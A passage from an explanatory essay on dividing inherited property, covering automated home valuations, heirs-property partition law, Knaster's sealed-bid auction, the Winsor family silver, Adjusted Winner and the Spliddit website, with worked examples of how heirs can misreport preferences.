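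*How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* (Firks, 2026) gives Zillow's error rates as of August 2026. The median difference between the estimate and the eventual sale price was 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for homes not on the market, so half of the estimates in each group were off by more than that. Firks is an Illinois real estate agent and has a commercial interest in persuading people that they need an agent, but the error rates are Zillow's own.

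An inherited house that nobody has listed belongs in the less accurate group. If it would sell for $480,000, the median error of 7.20% is $34,560, which would put the estimate at about $445,000 or $515,000. Those two figures are farther apart than the siblings' two appraisals. An automated estimate might reveal a gross mistake, such as an appraisal of $300,000, but it cannot show which of the two appraisers is closer. The errors also don't average out for a family with only one house to divide.

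The siblings could list the house to get a more accurate estimate, but the asking price would then influence the result. Firks compares this effect to an echo. If the siblings who want a high valuation choose the asking price, they may push up the estimate they later cite to support that price.

Zillow's *The Zestimate Explained* says that the estimate is less accurate in areas with few recent sales or unusual homes, and that the model does not account for custom features. Zillow does not value vacant land, so relatives who have inherited a field cannot get an estimate from it. A house that one family has owned for forty years may also be hard to value, because its last sale price is old and public records may not mention later work.

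In Firks's experience, condition is the largest source of error. Firks has seen estimates that were far too low because the owners had quietly improved the house for ten years, and others that were too high because the heating and wiring were original. An appraiser who inspects the house can see much of this, but the person living there may know more, including whether the basement floods and whether the extra bathroom had a permit.

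In a buyout, that person is often the one who wants to keep the house. If the nurse who moved in with her mother hopes to buy out her brother and sister, she has a reason to mention the damp and leave out the new boiler. Her siblings have the opposite incentive but less information. Zillow lets owners correct the facts it holds about their homes and uses the corrections in its estimate. This helps when the records are wrong, but it also means that someone with a financial interest may be supplying the data.

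As with the list of relatives, a tool for the whole family could question each sibling separately and calculate how much money depends on each disagreement. If the siblings disagree about whether the roof needs $30,000 of repairs, and needing them would lower the house's value by the same amount, the answer changes what the sibling keeping the house owes the others by $20,000. It therefore makes sense to have a roofer inspect the roof.

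### Paintings and furniture

Paintings, jewelry and furniture are harder for software to value because they have no equivalent of the county property register. Auction houses publish many of their prices, but private buyers and dealers usually don't. A program that works from a photograph also has to identify the object before it can price it. Most of a painting's value may depend on whether a famous artist or an unknown pupil made it, and a photograph may not show a signature on the back or damage under the varnish.

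Programs that compare artworks could help with attribution, but they raise the same problem as Copilot did in *Weber*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules cites a program that judges the similarity of two artworks as an example of AI evidence whose unreliability might be hard to detect. An heir who hopes to keep a painting gains if the program finds no resemblance to a famous artist's work, while the other heirs gain if it finds one.

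Zillow at least compares its estimates with later sale prices and publishes the error. Heirs should ask for the same kind of test before relying on a program that prices antiques from photographs. Without one, they can still use the program's figures to pick out the few objects in a house that might be valuable and send those to a specialist. A chatbot's estimate of $40 for a box of kitchenware is unlikely to do much harm even if it is off by $20.

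### How a court sets the buyout price

Heirs who cannot agree on the value of real estate can ask a court to set it. In the many American states that have adopted the Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act, the court's value also determines the price of a buyout. The act applies if at least one co-owner acquired the property from a relative and the co-owners have no binding agreement about dividing it.

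New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Uniform partition of heirs property act*, starts with a settlement conference at which both sides must negotiate in good faith. If all the co-owners agree on a value, or on a method of finding one, the court must use it, so they could choose an automated estimate if they all accepted its likely error. Otherwise the court normally appoints a licensed appraiser with no stake in the outcome. The co-owners have 30 days to object after the court sends them the appraisal, and the judge holds a hearing before setting the value, even if nobody objects. If an appraisal would cost more than it is worth as evidence, the judge can decide the value without one.

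If some co-owners ask for the property to be sold, the others can buy their shares. The price is the value of the whole property multiplied by the fraction for sale. Suppose two of the three siblings request a sale and the third lives in the house. If the court values it at $480,000, she can buy their two thirds for $320,000. The appraiser must value the property as if it had a single owner, so her siblings' shares are not discounted for being only part of a house. An outside buyer would probably pay less than a third of the house's value for a one-third share while somebody else lives there.

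She has 45 days after the notice of value to say she will buy, and then at least 60 days to pay. She must buy both shares, so the $40,000 difference between the appraisals may determine whether she can borrow enough to stay.

If the third sibling cannot pay, the court will probably order a sale on the open market, because a single house is rarely practical to divide. The house must first be offered for at least the value the court has set. If no buyer offers that much within a reasonable time, the judge can keep the house on the market or approve the best offer. This gives the siblings who want to sell a reason not to push the valuation too high. Suppose they persuade the court to accept $510,000, the third sibling can't afford the buyout, and the house sells for the best offer, $480,000. If selling costs take 5%, each sibling receives $152,000. The two who wanted to sell get only $2,000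 more each than they would have from a buyout at the low appraisal, and the third loses her home.

The buyout is partly a response to outsiders who acquired a small share to force a cheap sale. The Uniform Law Commission's summary, *The Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act* (2026), gives the example of three children who inherit their mother's farm. One sells his third to an investor, who asks a court to order a sale and may then buy the whole farm at a poorly attended auction for much less than it is worth. Under the act, the other two can buy the investor's third at the appraised price once the investor requests a sale. If several co-owners want to buy, New York gives priority to those who inherited their share and live on the property.

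A co-owner's attachment to the property can count against a forced sale, but it does not affect the buyout price. In *Cutting the Baby in Half*, Kuperman (2011) criticizes American partition law in general for ignoring subjective value. His example is two siblings fighting over their late grandfather's rocking chair. Cutting it in half would ruin it, and selling it to a stranger would give them a little money but leave both without the chair. Kuperman proposes that the court give the object to the sibling who values it more and base the payment to the other on the siblings' own valuations. The sibling who keeps a chair that would fetch $50 at auction might then pay several hundred dollars for it, but the court would first have to get honest valuations from both, for instance by asking for bids.

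## Bidding for heirlooms: sealed bids and the Winsor family silver

Kuperman proposes that courts base buyouts on siblings' own valuations, which requires a way to turn those valuations into payments. The Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus, Bronisław Knaster and Stefan Banach began to think about fair division during the Second World War, according to MacTutor's *Knaster*. In the 1940s, Knaster devised a sealed-bid auction in which the heir who gets an object compensates the others. It works well when the heirs bid honestly and have cash. Eight grandchildren who inherited the Winsor family's silver avoided paying one another by using an artificial currency and lotteries.

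### Knaster's procedure step by step

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara inherit a house in equal shares. Macmillan's *The Knaster Inheritance Procedure* breaks the method into four steps:

1. Each heir writes down what the house is worth to them, without seeing the other bids. Anna bids $300,000, Ben $240,000 and Clara $210,000.
2. The highest bidder gets the house and pays all but her own share of her bid into a pot. Anna's share is a third, so she pays in $200,000.
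3. The others take their shares of their own bids from the pot. Ben takes $80,000 and Clara takes $70,000.
4. All three divide the remaining $50,000 equally, receiving $16,667 each.

Anna ends up with the house and has paid $183,333, while Ben has $96,667 and Clara has $86,667. Each of them is $16,667 better off than with a third of the house at their own valuation, so the division is proportional. In general, with n heirs, someone who values the house at v ends up with v/n plus 1/n of the difference between the highest bid and the average bid. As Briata, Dall'Aglio and colleagues note in *The Shapley Value in the Knaster Gain Game* (2016), that difference is zero only if all the bids are the same. The extra money therefore comes from the siblings' disagreement about what the house is worth, which they would fight over in a buyout at an appraised price.

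Heirs can apply the procedure to several objects, one at a time. In Macmillan's example, four heirs bid on a house, a cabin and a boat. Carol gets the house and pays $114,875, Ted gets the cabin and pays $8,375, Bob gets the boat and $41,625, and Alice gets $81,625 but no objects. This assumes that the value of one object to an heir doesn't depend on who gets the others, which is reasonable for a house and a boat but not for a pair of candlesticks.

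Clara might still feel cheated. She and Ben have equal entitlements and both leave with only cash, but he gets $10,000 more because he bid more. With three or more heirs, the procedure does not guarantee an envy-free division. Time magazine describes a simpler family auction that avoids this problem, in which the winner pays the bid into the estate and everyone shares the money equally. If the three heirs bid aloud, the bidding should stop just above $240,000. Anna would pay that and get a third of it back, so the house would cost her about $160,000 and her siblings would get about $80,000 each. No heir would envy another, but Anna would keep most of the gain.

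### False bids

Anna can do better in Knaster's auction if she knows what Ben will bid. If she bids $241,000, she still gets the house but pays about $157,100, saving $26,200 that would have gone to Ben and Clara. Every $1,000 she takes off her bid saves her $444, as long as she still wins.

Ben can exploit the procedure too. If he knows that Anna will bid $300,000, he can bid $299,000 for a house he doesn't expect to get, and collect $109,800 instead of $96,700. The table shows what each heir ends up with, in thousands of dollars, valuing the house at its true worth to the heir who gets it.

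| Bids | House goes to | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | Anna | 116.7 | 96.7 | 86.7 |
| Anna bids 241 | Anna | 142.9 | 83.6 | 73.6 |
| Ben bids 299 | Anna | 110.1 | 109.8 | 80.1 |
| Anna bids 241 and Ben bids 299 | Ben | 96.7 | 57.0 | 86.3 |
| *A third of the heir's own valuation* | | 100 | 80 | 70 |

When only Anna misreports, Ben and Clara still get more than a third by their own valuations, so the result gives them no reason to be suspicious. When Anna and Ben both misreport, Ben has to pay $183,000 for a house he values at $240,000. Anna loses a house she values at $300,000 and ends up with less than a third of that amount. Clara, who bid honestly, gets almost exactly what she would have received if Anna and Ben had also bid honestly.

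A false bid is risky even if only one heir tries it. Suppose Anna bids $241,000 because she expects Ben to bid $240,000, but he bids $245,000. She gets $84,700 in cash, whereas an honest bid would have won her the house, for a net gain of $116,100. Knaster's procedure guarantees an heir a third by her own valuation only if she bids that valuation.

Heirs who know little about each other may still have a reason to misreport. Suppose there are two heirs, and each knows only that the other's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between $200,000 and $400,000. If both want the highest average gain, each should bid a third of the way from their own valuation toward $300,000, provided the other does the same. An heir with a high valuation bids below it because she expects to pay, and an heir with a low valuation bids above it because he expects to receive. The house still goes to the heir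 who values it more, but the result may no longer be proportional. If the valuations are $220,000 and $210,000, the winner pays $121,700 and gains $98,300, less than half of what she thinks the house is worth.

Groups of heirs can manipulate the auction more safely. Briata and colleagues describe how two or more heirs can tell each other their true valuations, all bid the highest one and share the profit. If Anna and Clara both bid $300,000, they gain $10,000 between them at Ben's expense. An alliance of Anna and Ben would gain $6,667, and one of Ben and Clara $3,333. Such alliances are easy to imagine when two siblings get along and the third doesn't. Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, worked through the division of five parcels among five people and discussed the effect of coalitions. According to *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (2018), this was a real case of dividing gifts by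 Knaster's method.

Two heirs could avoid sealed bids by having one name a price and the other decide whether to buy or sell at it. *Fair Division with Money and Prices* (2022) mentions business partners who use such a rule, called a Texas shoot-out, to separate. Suppose only Anna and Ben inherit the house, and it is worth $300,000 to Anna. If she names that price, she is sure of $150,000 in money or value, whichever Ben chooses. But if she knows that the house is worth $240,000 to him, she can name $241,000, and he will sell her his half for $120,500. In *Divide-and-Choose Games and the Shapley Value*, Van Essen and Wooders (2026) study versions of this approach for larger groups and show that it is equivalent to the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing a group's gains according to what each member contributes.

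LibreTexts' *Discrete Methods Sealed Bids and Markers*, a teaching text, warns that sealed bids may not produce a fair division if the players know each other's preferences. Siblings usually know these at least roughly. An adviser to Anna alone could properly suggest a lower bid and explain the risk, but a program that collects bids for the whole family should not give that advice. It should also keep every bid secret until all the heirs have committed to theirs.

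### The heir without cash

LibreTexts also assumes that nobody will say, "I want the house and I will do anything to get it," but in many inheritance disputes somebody says roughly that.

Suppose Anna feels that way but can raise only $150,000. Beating Ben's $240,000 bid would require her to pay at least about $156,700, which she cannot afford. If she bids slightly less than Ben, she receives about $83,000, which is less than a third by her own valuation, and the house goes to someone who values it $60,000 less than she does. Briata and colleagues explicitly assume that no participant has a limited budget. Macmillan calls the need for cash the procedure's key drawback. MacTutor gives an example in which a woman owes her siblings £5,700 for a car, then jokingly dismisses the possibility that she doesn't have the money as a "little practical difficulty".

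Getting a loan would solve only part of the problem. Like most procedures that use compensation, Knaster's treats a dollar as worth the same to every heir. An heir with few savings may suffer more from paying $183,000 than her better-off siblings benefit from receiving it. She may also bid less than a richer heir, even if she cares about the house just as much, because she needs the money for other things.

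Attachment also costs the winner money. Suppose Anna thinks the house would sell for $240,000 and adds $60,000 to her bid because she grew up there. The extra $60,000 increases her payment by $26,700. Under a court-supervised buyout at an appraised value of $240,000, she would pay $160,000 however much she loved the place. Ben and Clara could say that she is getting something she values at $300,000 and should share the gain. Anna could reply that they are charging her for her memories. Knaster's procedure makes her share the gain, as Ben and Clara would want, and a program that uses it should make that clear to heirs before they bid.

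### Dividing the Winsor silver

Mary Anna Lee Paine Winsor died at 93 and left two trunks of silver for her eight grandchildren to divide. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1990), in *The Fair and Efficient Division of the Winsor Family Silver*, describe how the grandchildren did it without "distasteful direct monetary payments".

Without payments, it is hard to find out how much anyone wants an object. In a puzzle about 30 heirlooms in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, a brother complains that he and his two sisters can each "jump up and down and say how much we value each one". In an auction with real money, an heir who exaggerates may have to pay more than the object is worth to them. The Winsor procedure instead assumed that each grandchild had the same fixed amount of an artificial currency. Since the currency was worthless outside the division, a richer grandchild had no advantage, and anyone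 who spent more on one object had less for the rest.

The grandchildren stated their preferences for the objects that more than one person wanted, and from these the procedure worked out what each would buy. It represented the preferences roughly as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, numbers that describe how someone chooses between gambles. If a grandchild gives a teapot 80 points and a tray 10, a one-in-eight chance of the teapot should be as good to him as the tray for certain. A ranking would show that he prefers the teapot but not by how much.

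The procedure needed this information because it sold chances of getting objects as well as the objects themselves. In a simplified version, two grandchildren, Ruth and Sam, are dividing three pieces of silver. Ruth gives the teapot 60 points, the tray 20 and the ladle 20. Sam gives them 80, 10 and 10. If Sam gets the teapot, Ruth can get at most 40 points, and if Ruth gets it, Sam can get at most 20. No division of whole objects gives both of them at least 50 points, and they have ruled out cash compensation. A lottery for the teapot can still give each of them a fair chance before the draw.

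The procedure sets the odds by creating a market. It first rescales the grandchildren's points so that each can spend their whole budget and every object is sold exactly once. Here it multiplies Ruth's points by 4/3, which makes the teapot worth 80 to both of them. Each object's price is then the second-highest valuation, so the teapot is priced at 80 and the tray and ladle at 10 each. The prices add up to 100, so Ruth and Sam each get 50 units to spend. Ruth buys the tray and the ladle for 20 and spends her other 30 on a 37.5% chance of the teapot. Sam spends all 50 on the remaining 62.5%. On average, Ruth gets 62.5 of her original points and Sam gets 50 of his.

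The result may look much less fair after the draw. If Ruth wins the teapot, she has all three pieces and Sam has nothing. With two trunks of silver, this is less of a risk because most pieces can go to someone outright. In a market of this kind, eight people never need to draw lots for more than seven objects. But a grandchild who loses several draws may still feel unfairly treated, even though the odds were fair.

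In Next Avenue's *A Clever Way to Divvy Up Items After a Parent's Death*, four siblings had an even longer list to divide, with 724 items. They rejected taking turns because they thought it would take too long and give the family less value. Like the Winsors, they kept some items out of the formal process. They agreed to sell the coins, and to deal with the books, linens and jewelry informally after dividing the more significant items.

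### Does the pricing reward honesty?

Pratt and Zeckhauser modeled their prices on a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder gets the object but pays the second-highest bid. If Anna and Ben bid against each other for a stranger's property in such an auction, Anna would pay Ben's $240,000 whether she bid $300,000 or $241,000. Lowering her bid would save her nothing and might lose her the object. In Knaster's procedure, lowering it from $300,000 to $241,000 saved her $26,200.

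The protection is weaker in a market with artificial currency, because what someone reports about one object affects all the prices. In the example, Sam could understate how much he wants the teapot by giving it 64 points and the other two pieces 18 each. Ruth would then have to spend 36 units on the tray and ladle, leaving her enough for only a 22% chance of the teapot. Sam's chance would rise from 62.5% to 78%. But if he went too far and gave the teapot only 50 points and the others 25 each, he would get the tray, the ladle and a 17% chance of the teapot. By his true preferences that is worth 33 points, compared with the 50 he would have received by reporting honestly. With eight grandchildren, each person's numbers determine fewer of the prices, so such manipulation should be harder and bring smaller gains.

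Another advantage of second-price rules is that if nobody else wants the ladle, its price is zero and Ruth gets it without using any of her budget. Pratt (2008), in *Some neglected axioms in fair division*, shows that some other plausible fairness conditions would raise the price to at least the average of the two highest valuations. Ruth would then have less to spend on the teapot because she likes a ladle that nobody else wants, which Pratt calls "spiteful". A designer therefore has to choose which fairness conditions to give up.

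Pratt's paper also considers people with unequal entitlements. Its condition is that people who share an object, and get nothing else, should share it in proportion to their entitlements. If Ruth were entitled to two thirds of the estate and the teapot were the only object, she should have a two-in-three chance of getting it. The price procedures Pratt proposed a year earlier meet this condition, unlike other prominent efficient procedures.

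The underlying mathematics predates 1990. *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1973) showed that dividing a bundle of goods efficiently is equivalent to a problem of selecting public projects. Dividing the Winsor silver gave Zeckhauser a chance to use such ideas in a real family.

### Equitable but not understood

Pratt and Zeckhauser report that most participants did not fully understand the procedure or "the preference information desired". They also report that the procedure handled the major considerations well and that people regarded it as equitable.

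Misunderstanding the questions is perhaps a worse problem than not understanding the procedure. Most people accept an election result without being able to explain how the seats are calculated, but an heir who misunderstands the questions may get the wrong silver. Suppose Ruth thinks her points should reflect what the pieces would sell for, and gives them 80, 10 and 10. Her list is now identical to Sam's, so the procedure can't take into account that she likes the tray and ladle more than he does. It might give each of them an even chance of every piece, which is worth 50 points to Ruth instead of 62.5. She might never notice and might sincerely call the result equitable.

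The grandchildren may have had good reasons for their verdict. Everyone had the same budget, nobody had to pay a cousin, and each may have been happy with the pieces they took home. They may also have trusted the people in charge. If they were satisfied because they liked their silver, a program that matches objects to preferences equally well might work for another family. But a stranger's program might do worse, even with identical calculations, if their satisfaction came from trusting a relative.

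The designers of the procedure also wrote the account of its success. Pratt's full name, John Winsor Pratt, suggests that he was related to the family whose silver was divided. If so, he could have known the family well, and his relatives could have been more willing to take part but reluctant to tell him that they disliked the result. If he was one of the heirs, he had a conflict of interest like that of an executor who wants to keep the house and chooses its appraiser.

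The case shows that a real family could use a sophisticated procedure to divide objects without money, which theory alone could not establish. Whether it was better than taking turns is unknown, because no comparable group of grandchildren divided the same silver that way. Families who agree to such an experiment are also probably on better terms than those who end up in court. *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* lists the silver and Flood's parcels among the few real cases where people have used formal division methods. Laboratory experiments have since tested more directly what people consider fair. Later systems that ask heirs to distribute points among objects are simpler to explain, but they also depend on people understanding what the points mean.

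A language model could help by asking each heir questions in ordinary language, such as whether Sam would give up the tray for a one-in-eight chance of the teapot, and flagging answers that contradicted the heir's points. It could also publish the prices and the odds after the division, so that a suspicious cousin could have somebody else check the arithmetic. But the grandchildren may have bid honestly partly because they didn't understand the procedure well enough to manipulate it. An heir privately advised by a language model could learn within minutes that giving the teapot 64 points is better than giving it 80.

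## Dividing by points: Adjusted Winner and the Spliddit website

Two heirs who are willing to share one object can use much simpler arithmetic than the Winsor grandchildren, who needed lotteries and a market with invented prices. Under Adjusted Winner, which Steven Brams and Alan Taylor developed in the 1990s, each heir divides 100 points among the objects in the estate. Objects then move from one heir to the other until both have the same total, each counting by their own points. The public website Spliddit later used points to divide goods among larger groups.

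### Thirteen percent of a flat

Suppose Nora and Paul inherit equal shares of a flat, a car, some silver and a keepsake. Each assigns points to the items without seeing the other's list.

| | Flat | Car | Silver | Keepsake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Paul | 65 | 15 | 15 | 5 |

Each object first goes to the heir who gave it more points. Paul gets the flat, worth 65 points to him, and Nora gets everything else, worth 50 to her. Paul is ahead, so he has to give something up. NYU's *Adjusted Winner* explains how to choose what moves first: for each object the leader holds, divide the leader's points by the other person's and start with the smallest ratio. That object costs the leader least for every point the other person gains. Paul holds only the flat, so Nora gets a fraction p of it, chosen to make their totals equal:

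50 + 50p = 65 − 65p

This gives p = 15/115, or about 13%, and both end up with about 56.5 points.

When the leader holds several items, the order of transfer matters. In NYU's divorce example, Carol is ahead and holds a retirement account (50 points to Bob's 40) and a summer cottage (15 to his 10). The account has the lower ratio of her points to his, 1.25 against 1.5, so it is transferred first, and giving Bob a sixth of it is enough to equalize their totals. The procedure never splits more than one item.

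If Nora and Paul assign their points honestly, the result is envy-free, equitable and efficient. Nora still has to decide what to do with her 13% of the flat. If the flat would sell for €300,000, Paul could pay her about €39,000 for her share. But the procedure guarantees her a share of the flat, not money, and she may not think €39,000 is worth the 6.5 points she assigned to that share.

Bredereck, Briman and colleagues (2026), in *Adjusted Winner*, replace splitting an item with selling it. In their example, a couple are dividing a watch, four artworks and a designer bag. Adjusted Winner would split the watch, leaving each of them with about 52.8 points. Selling it and dividing the proceeds unevenly leaves each with 52. The method lets a mediator limit the total loss from selling, including emotional loss, and mark an heirloom as unsellable. But unlike the original method, it does not guarantee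 an equitable or envy-free result. A sale would also defeat the purpose for Paul. If the flat sold for the equivalent of 55 points, he and Nora would have 52.5 points each, but his would all be in cash and a stranger would own the flat.

### If Nora sees Paul's list

The guarantees depend on both heirs reporting their points truthfully, an assumption that *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) makes explicit. If Nora finds out what Paul has reported, she can claim to want the flat almost as much as he does, and report 64 points for it, 15.4 each for the car and the silver, and 5.2 for the keepsake. She still outbids him on the three smaller items, but her reported points for them now total only 36, so Paul has to give up 22% of the flat. She ends up with 61.2 points by her true values, and he ends up with 50.4 by his. If the flat is worth €300,000, the lie gains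 her about €28,000.

If Paul knows her honest list, he can do the same by reporting 51 points for the flat, 19.6 each for the car and the silver, and 9.8 for the keepsake.

| Reports | Paul's part of the flat | Nora's true points | Paul's true points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 87% | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Only Nora misreports | 78% | 61.2 | 50.4 |
| Only Paul misreports | 99% | 50.5 | 64.4 |
| Both misreport | 13% | 43.5 | 43.5 |

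When both misreport, each receives what the other would have received if both had been honest. Nora gets most of the flat, Paul gets the car, the silver and the keepsake, and both would rather swap. As in Knaster's auction, when only one heir misreports, the other has no obvious cause for complaint. The official result in the second row is 50.4 points each, which looks equitable.

A laboratory experiment published in 2005 tested how people use Adjusted Winner to divide two goods that can be split. When both participants knew each other's values and wanted the same things, their decisions moved toward efficient divisions, but only a third of the outcomes were envy-free. When they were less certain of each other's preferences, they bid more strategically, yet twice as many outcomes were envy-free. When both knew that they ranked the goods differently, they greatly misrepresented their values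 and still came close to the maximum for both efficiency and envy-freeness. With two goods and opposite favorites, each person can probably exaggerate a lot and still get the one they prefer. Two siblings who grew up together and both want the family home are closer to the first group, which had the fewest envy-free outcomes.

### Four brothers and thirty pieces of furniture

The website Spliddit went online on November 4, 2014. *Spliddit* (Goldman and Procaccia, 2014) describes three free tools, for dividing rent, goods and credit for joint work. Tools for chores and taxi fares followed. Inheritance was the "paradigmatic use case" for the goods tool. Each heir divided 1,000 points among the items and could take sentimental value into account. Users could also mark each item as divisible or indivisible.

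Spliddit's first algorithm for goods looked for an envy-free division, or a proportional one if no envy-free division existed. If neither existed, it tried to give each heir their maximin share, which is the value an heir could secure by sorting everything into piles, one per heir, and taking the one left after the others have chosen. Among the divisions that met the highest achievable standard, it chose one with the largest point total.

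In January 2016 a user wrote that he and his three brothers had to divide more than 30 pieces of inherited furniture and that Spliddit would "save us a fist fight". He had tried the demonstration with three people and five items, each worth 200 points to everyone, and asked why the program had given one person three items and the others one each. In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) explain that no envy-free or proportional division existed. However one sorts five items into three piles, some pile has at most one item, so everyone's maximin share was 200 points. Dividing the items three, one and one met that standard, as did two, two and one. Because both divisions totaled 1,000 points, the algorithm did not favor the more even one.

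On May 24, 2016, Spliddit switched to the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the heirs' points. The lopsided division gives 600 × 200 × 200, or 24 million. The more even one gives 400 × 400 × 200, or 32 million, so the program now chooses it. The European CREA platform applies the same solution to real estate.

Spliddit previously used Adjusted Winner for two people, but almost every division required them to split an item. The Nash solution gives Paul the whole flat and Nora the rest, for a product of 65 × 50. Nora gets no part of the flat even if they mark it as divisible. This division is also envy-free and efficient, but Nora gets 50 points instead of 56.5. If the heirs have to choose between the two methods, Nora's adviser should recommend Adjusted Winner and Paul's should recommend the Nash solution. Someone advising both should tell them that the choice is worth about €39,000.

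### Envy-free up to one good

Even when every possible division leaves someone envious, the Nash solution guarantees a division that is efficient and envy-free up to one good, meaning that any heir's envy of another would end if one item were removed from the other's share. In the brother's test, the person with one item envies those with two, but that envy ends once one of the two items is removed. The old division fails this standard because removing one item from the share of three still leaves two.

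The guarantee can be weak. In *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, Hsu (2025) imagines Alice and Bob dividing two $1 coins and a $5 note. If Alice gets one coin and Bob gets the rest, she has $1 to his $6, but the division still meets the guarantee because she wouldn't envy him without the note. It fails a stricter test, envy-freeness up to any good, which requires her envy to disappear whichever of Bob's items she ignores. The Nash solution would at least give Alice both coins, since 2 × 5 is more than 1 × 6.

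*Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods* reports that the Nash solution was fully envy-free in only 46% of 914 real divisions from Spliddit. A version of the egalitarian solution, which puts the worst-off person first, was envy-free in 55%. On artificial data, the figures were 90% and 98%. The paper speculates that the results differ because real people's valuations are more alike. Heirs who all want the same few objects are hard to satisfy under any method.

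The guarantee also doesn't protect an honest heir from a dishonest one. Suppose Nora pretends to care only about the flat and the keepsake, giving them 75 and 25 of her 100 points. If all four items are indivisible, the Nash solution then gives her both, worth 60 by her true values, and leaves Paul with the car and the silver, worth 30 to him, down from 65. The division is still envy-free up to one good, because without the flat her pile contains only a keepsake that he values at 5. Shah (2017), in *Making the World Fairer*, suggests that roommates who don't know each other's preferences may want to answer truthfully, to be sure of a room they won't regret, but siblings usually know more about each other.

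### Explaining the promise instead of the algorithm

Spliddit explained its guarantees to users and left out most of the mathematics. Caragiannis and colleagues reason that people are more likely to adopt a result if they understand why it is fair, and that the algorithms would be much harder to explain than the guarantees. Goldman and Procaccia offered a single algorithm for each task, partly so they could focus on explaining its properties well.

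This is a sensible answer to the problem with the Winsor silver, where most participants never fully understood the procedure. A brother who doubts the result can check it without trusting the software, by crossing off the best item in his sister's pile and seeing whether he would still want to trade piles.

The Post-Gazette's *CMU professor's Spliddit website helps divide bills, credit, material items fairly* (2014) repeated the website's promise of "indisputable fairness guarantees". The proofs behind the guarantees are sound, but they rest on assumptions that an heir can easily dispute. They assume that all participants have equal claims, so the guarantees mean little to a widow who is entitled to half the estate while two children get a quarter each. They also assume that the list of items is already settled.

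The site drew almost 20,000 visitors in its first week. By the fall of 2017, Shah reported more than 100,000 users and 35,000 solved cases. Rent disputes accounted for over 25,000 of these, leaving fewer than 10,000 for the other four tools together. Researchers have used the site's data widely and have asked users to judge divisions of their own disputes.

Many of the goods divisions in Spliddit's records may come from users trying out an example, as the brother with the furniture did. *Fair Division through Information Withholding* (2019) analyzed 2,212 cases with three to ten people and up to 93 items, and 1,821 of them (82%) had exactly three people and six items. *Putting Fair Division on the Map* (2025) used about 3,000 cases submitted by 2022, and 1,847 of them had three people and six items, although the paper describes the cases as problems that users really hoped to solve. It is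 unlikely that so many families had the same numbers of heirs and heirlooms. None of these figures shows how many estates Spliddit has helped to divide.

Spliddit stopped working in 2022. On his home page, Ariel Procaccia credits Nisarg Shah and Soroush Ebadian with reviving it, apparently around 2024, and still lists it among his projects. A free academic service may disappear while an estate is still open, so heirs who use one should save their points and the result. Open-source software reduces this risk because anyone can run a copy. *Fast & Fair* presents a newer website of this kind, which accepts algorithms from outside contributors and explains the outcomes to users.

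### When the whole is worth more than its parts

Like Knaster's auction, Adjusted Winner and Spliddit assume that values are additive, meaning that a pile is worth the sum of its items' values. Goldman and Procaccia say that the fairness guarantees depend on this assumption, and that it also makes preferences easy to collect. An heir has to write down only 30 numbers for 30 pieces of furniture, but without the assumption might have to value more than a billion possible piles.

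Adding up points item by item can misstate the value of things that belong together, such as a pair of candlesticks. Suppose Nora would give 300 of her 1,000 Spliddit points for the pair but only 50 for a single candlestick. If she puts 150 on each and receives only one, the program counts it as 150 points, which is 100 more than it is worth to her. The family can avoid this by listing the pair as one item.

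Two pianos are harder to divide because Paul has room for only one and would give 200 points for either. If he puts 200 on each, he may get both, and the program will count the useless second piano as another 200. If he puts points on only one, he may get neither, even though the other would have suited him just as well. Listing the pianos as one item would make the problem worse.

A farm's barn, fields and herd may be worth little separately. Suppose a brother and sister each value the working farm at 800 points and everything else at 200. If they list the farm's parts separately, the program may give the fields to one and the barn to the other, and neither can farm. If they list the farm as one item, the points reflect its value as a working farm, but keeping it whole gives one heir 800 points and the other 200, so the family again needs a buyout or a sale. Whoever draws up the list can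 therefore influence the outcome, and an executor who wants the farm has a reason to list it whole. A tool meant to serve all the heirs should get their agreement on the list before anyone assigns points.

The theory extends somewhat beyond additive values. Caragiannis and colleagues generalize their main result to cases where each extra item adds less value the more an heir already has. This covers the pianos but not the candlesticks or the farm, where each extra item adds more. *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations* (2017) studies looser fairness guarantees for a wider range of preferences. Even where such guarantees exist, someone has to find out how much the heirs value different combinations of items.

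Some heirs won't assign numbers. A daughter who finds it offensive to give her mother's ring 140 points may leave it blank, and the program will treat the ring as worthless to her. Points also can't express conditions. She may not mind her brother having the ring as long as he doesn't sell it, or may care only that it doesn't go to his wife. Families can take such objects out of the pool, as the Winsors did with some, but this works only if they can agree on them separately.

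### Saying it in words

Language models could let heirs describe these preferences instead of scoring them. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for auctions in which people bid on combinations of goods, with a separate language model acting as each bidder's proxy. In the most conversational version, the proxy starts with an open question about what the person wants. It can then ask what a particular bundle is worth, or whether the person would prefer something else at the current prices. It uses the answers to build a list of bundles and their values. Any larger bundle is worth as much as the most valuable listed bundle inside it.

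Such a list could show Nora's values for the candlesticks, with 50 for either one and 300 for both, and for the pianos, with 200 for either and no extra entry for the pair. The best proxy reached nearly efficient results with up to five times fewer questions than a standard method that doesn't use language models.

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applies a similar idea to assigning university courses, where students also care about combinations. A single free-text statement from each student made the allocation up to 20% more efficient. Students, like heirs dividing furniture, don't pay for what they get, so course allocation is a closer comparison than an auction.

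But both experiments used simulated people. In the auctions, other language models played the bidders, based on short written descriptions. One bidder, Carlos, likes only red fruit and has $7 to spend. Unlike these simulated bidders, a grieving daughter may contradict herself or say what she thinks her brother wants to hear. Huang and colleagues also assume that bidders tell the truth.

Some of their proxies also guess the value of bundles they haven't asked about, then reduce the guess by a quarter so that nobody overpays. That is prudent in an auction, but in an inheritance without payments it could put a quiet heir at a disadvantage, because more of that heir's values would be discounted guesses.

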